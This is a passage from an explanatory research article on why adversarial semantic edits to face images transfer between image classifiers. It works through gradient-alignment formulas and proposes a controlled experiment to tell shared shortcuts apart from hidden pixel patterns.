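Fixing c at 0.2 is a simplification, because in the theorem c depends on the classifier and the chosen directions, and it can change whenever someone adds an attribute. The formula also treats every attribute as if it were as influential as the strongest one, so adding an attribute that the classifier ignores would raise the upper bound without helping the attacker. Joshi and colleagues also found that edits in their digit experiment did less damage when they passed through a nonlinear step. Real face editors are highly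 nonlinear, so a linear bound may describe them poorly.

Neither argument predicts transfer, because each involves only one classifier. In the linear argument, the attacker uses the source model's slopes to choose the direction of every small change. Suppose a second classifier's slopes are the same size but match the source model's in sign for only 60 of the 100 entries. The other 40 cancel most of the effect, so the second classifier's score shifts by 2 instead of 10. If only 50 match, the score doesn't shift at all.

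The bound has the same limitation. If one classifier responds only to the first five of ten attributes and another only to the last five, both can have the same bound of 0.61, yet the edits an attacker needs to fool one have no effect on the other.

### Adding the second classifier

Demontis and colleagues supply the missing part. They use a linear approximation of the unseen classifier's loss near the original picture. If the attacker makes a change of length ε along the source model's gradient, the unseen classifier's loss rises by about

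ε × cos(angle between the two gradients) × length of the unseen classifier's gradient.

With a change of length 2 and a gradient of length 1.5, an attacker with full access could raise the loss by 3. If the cosine between the two classifiers' gradients is 0.2, the transferred attack raises it by only 0.6.

The four explanations can be related to the terms of the formula. Two classifiers have a high cosine if they rely on the same features, whether visible shortcuts or hidden patterns. A long gradient makes a classifier fragile under any well-aligned attack, which resembles the pattern of weaker classifiers failing most. A longer change raises the loss of every classifier with a positive cosine, and usually also increases the margin on the source model.

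Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and found that alignment and gradient length were both related to transfer. In the digit test, the source and unseen models learned from separate sets of 5,900 pictures, so shared training pictures can't explain the result. Simpler source models usually worked better. Their loss varies less when the training data changes, so an attack made on them is less likely to depend on the particular examples they learned from.

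The formula also works for attributes if we replace the pixel gradients with the slopes for each attribute. With a single attribute, the cosine can only be 1 or −1. Adding glasses then harms every classifier that responds to glasses in the same direction as the source model, and helps all the others. With more attributes, the classifiers' slopes can differ in more ways. If the slopes were unrelated, the cosine for k attributes would typically be about 1/√k in size, which is 0.41 for six attributes. For 150,528 pixel values, it would be about 0.003.

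Edits found by searching over a few attributes can, by chance, transfer well to one unseen classifier and fail on the next, so a study needs to test several. The linear approximation of the loss is also less reliable for semantic edits than for faint noise, because semantic edits change the image more, and the approximation holds for large changes only if the loss is close to linear.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

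A good test needs classifiers whose shortcuts the researchers already know. They could train ten smile classifiers of various designs on photographs in which most smiling people wear glasses, and ten more on photographs in which glasses and smiles are unrelated. No two classifiers would share training photographs. The researchers could adjust the amount of training data until both groups were equally accurate on a balanced test set, so that they would not mistake generally poor performance for reliance on a shortcut.

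One classifier with the glasses shortcut would be the source model. The search would start from 2,000 photographs that all twenty classifiers get right. Like the attack by Luo and colleagues, it would change both the attribute settings and fine pixel detail, and it would record the two separately. The researchers would then make several versions of each photograph:

- the searched edit, once with a small margin on the source model and once with a large one, at equal visible strength
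- a random edit of the same kind and strength
- a redrawn edit, in which a different editor applies the searched attribute settings without the pixel detail
- the pixel detail alone, added to the original photograph.

Ten people would label every version of a photograph without seeing the original. If any version got the original label from fewer than nine of them, the photograph would be excluded from every comparison.

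| Comparison on the unseen classifiers | Revealing result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the glasses shortcut | Redrawn edits that add or remove glasses fool the shortcut classifiers more often | Shared shortcuts |
| Searched and random edits | Equal error rates, highest for the least accurate classifiers | General difficulty |
| Pixel detail alone and redrawn edit | The detail fools them and the redrawn edit doesn't | Hidden patterns |
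| Large and small source margin | More errors at the large margin | Margin |

Redrawing the edit with a different editor is a better test than purification, because the second editor would be unlikely to reproduce a hidden pattern, even a smooth one. A larger margin may come from a stronger change to the glasses or from stronger pixel detail. Redrawing both the large-margin and small-margin edits would show which.

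If about 20% of the edits succeed, the difference between two versions has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points with 2,000 photographs. Individual classifiers may differ by more than that, so each group needs ten classifiers. The researchers could also measure every classifier's attribute slopes before the attack. If the formula from Demontis and colleagues holds for edits this large, the redrawn edits should most often fool the classifiers whose slopes are large and point in the same direction as the source model's.
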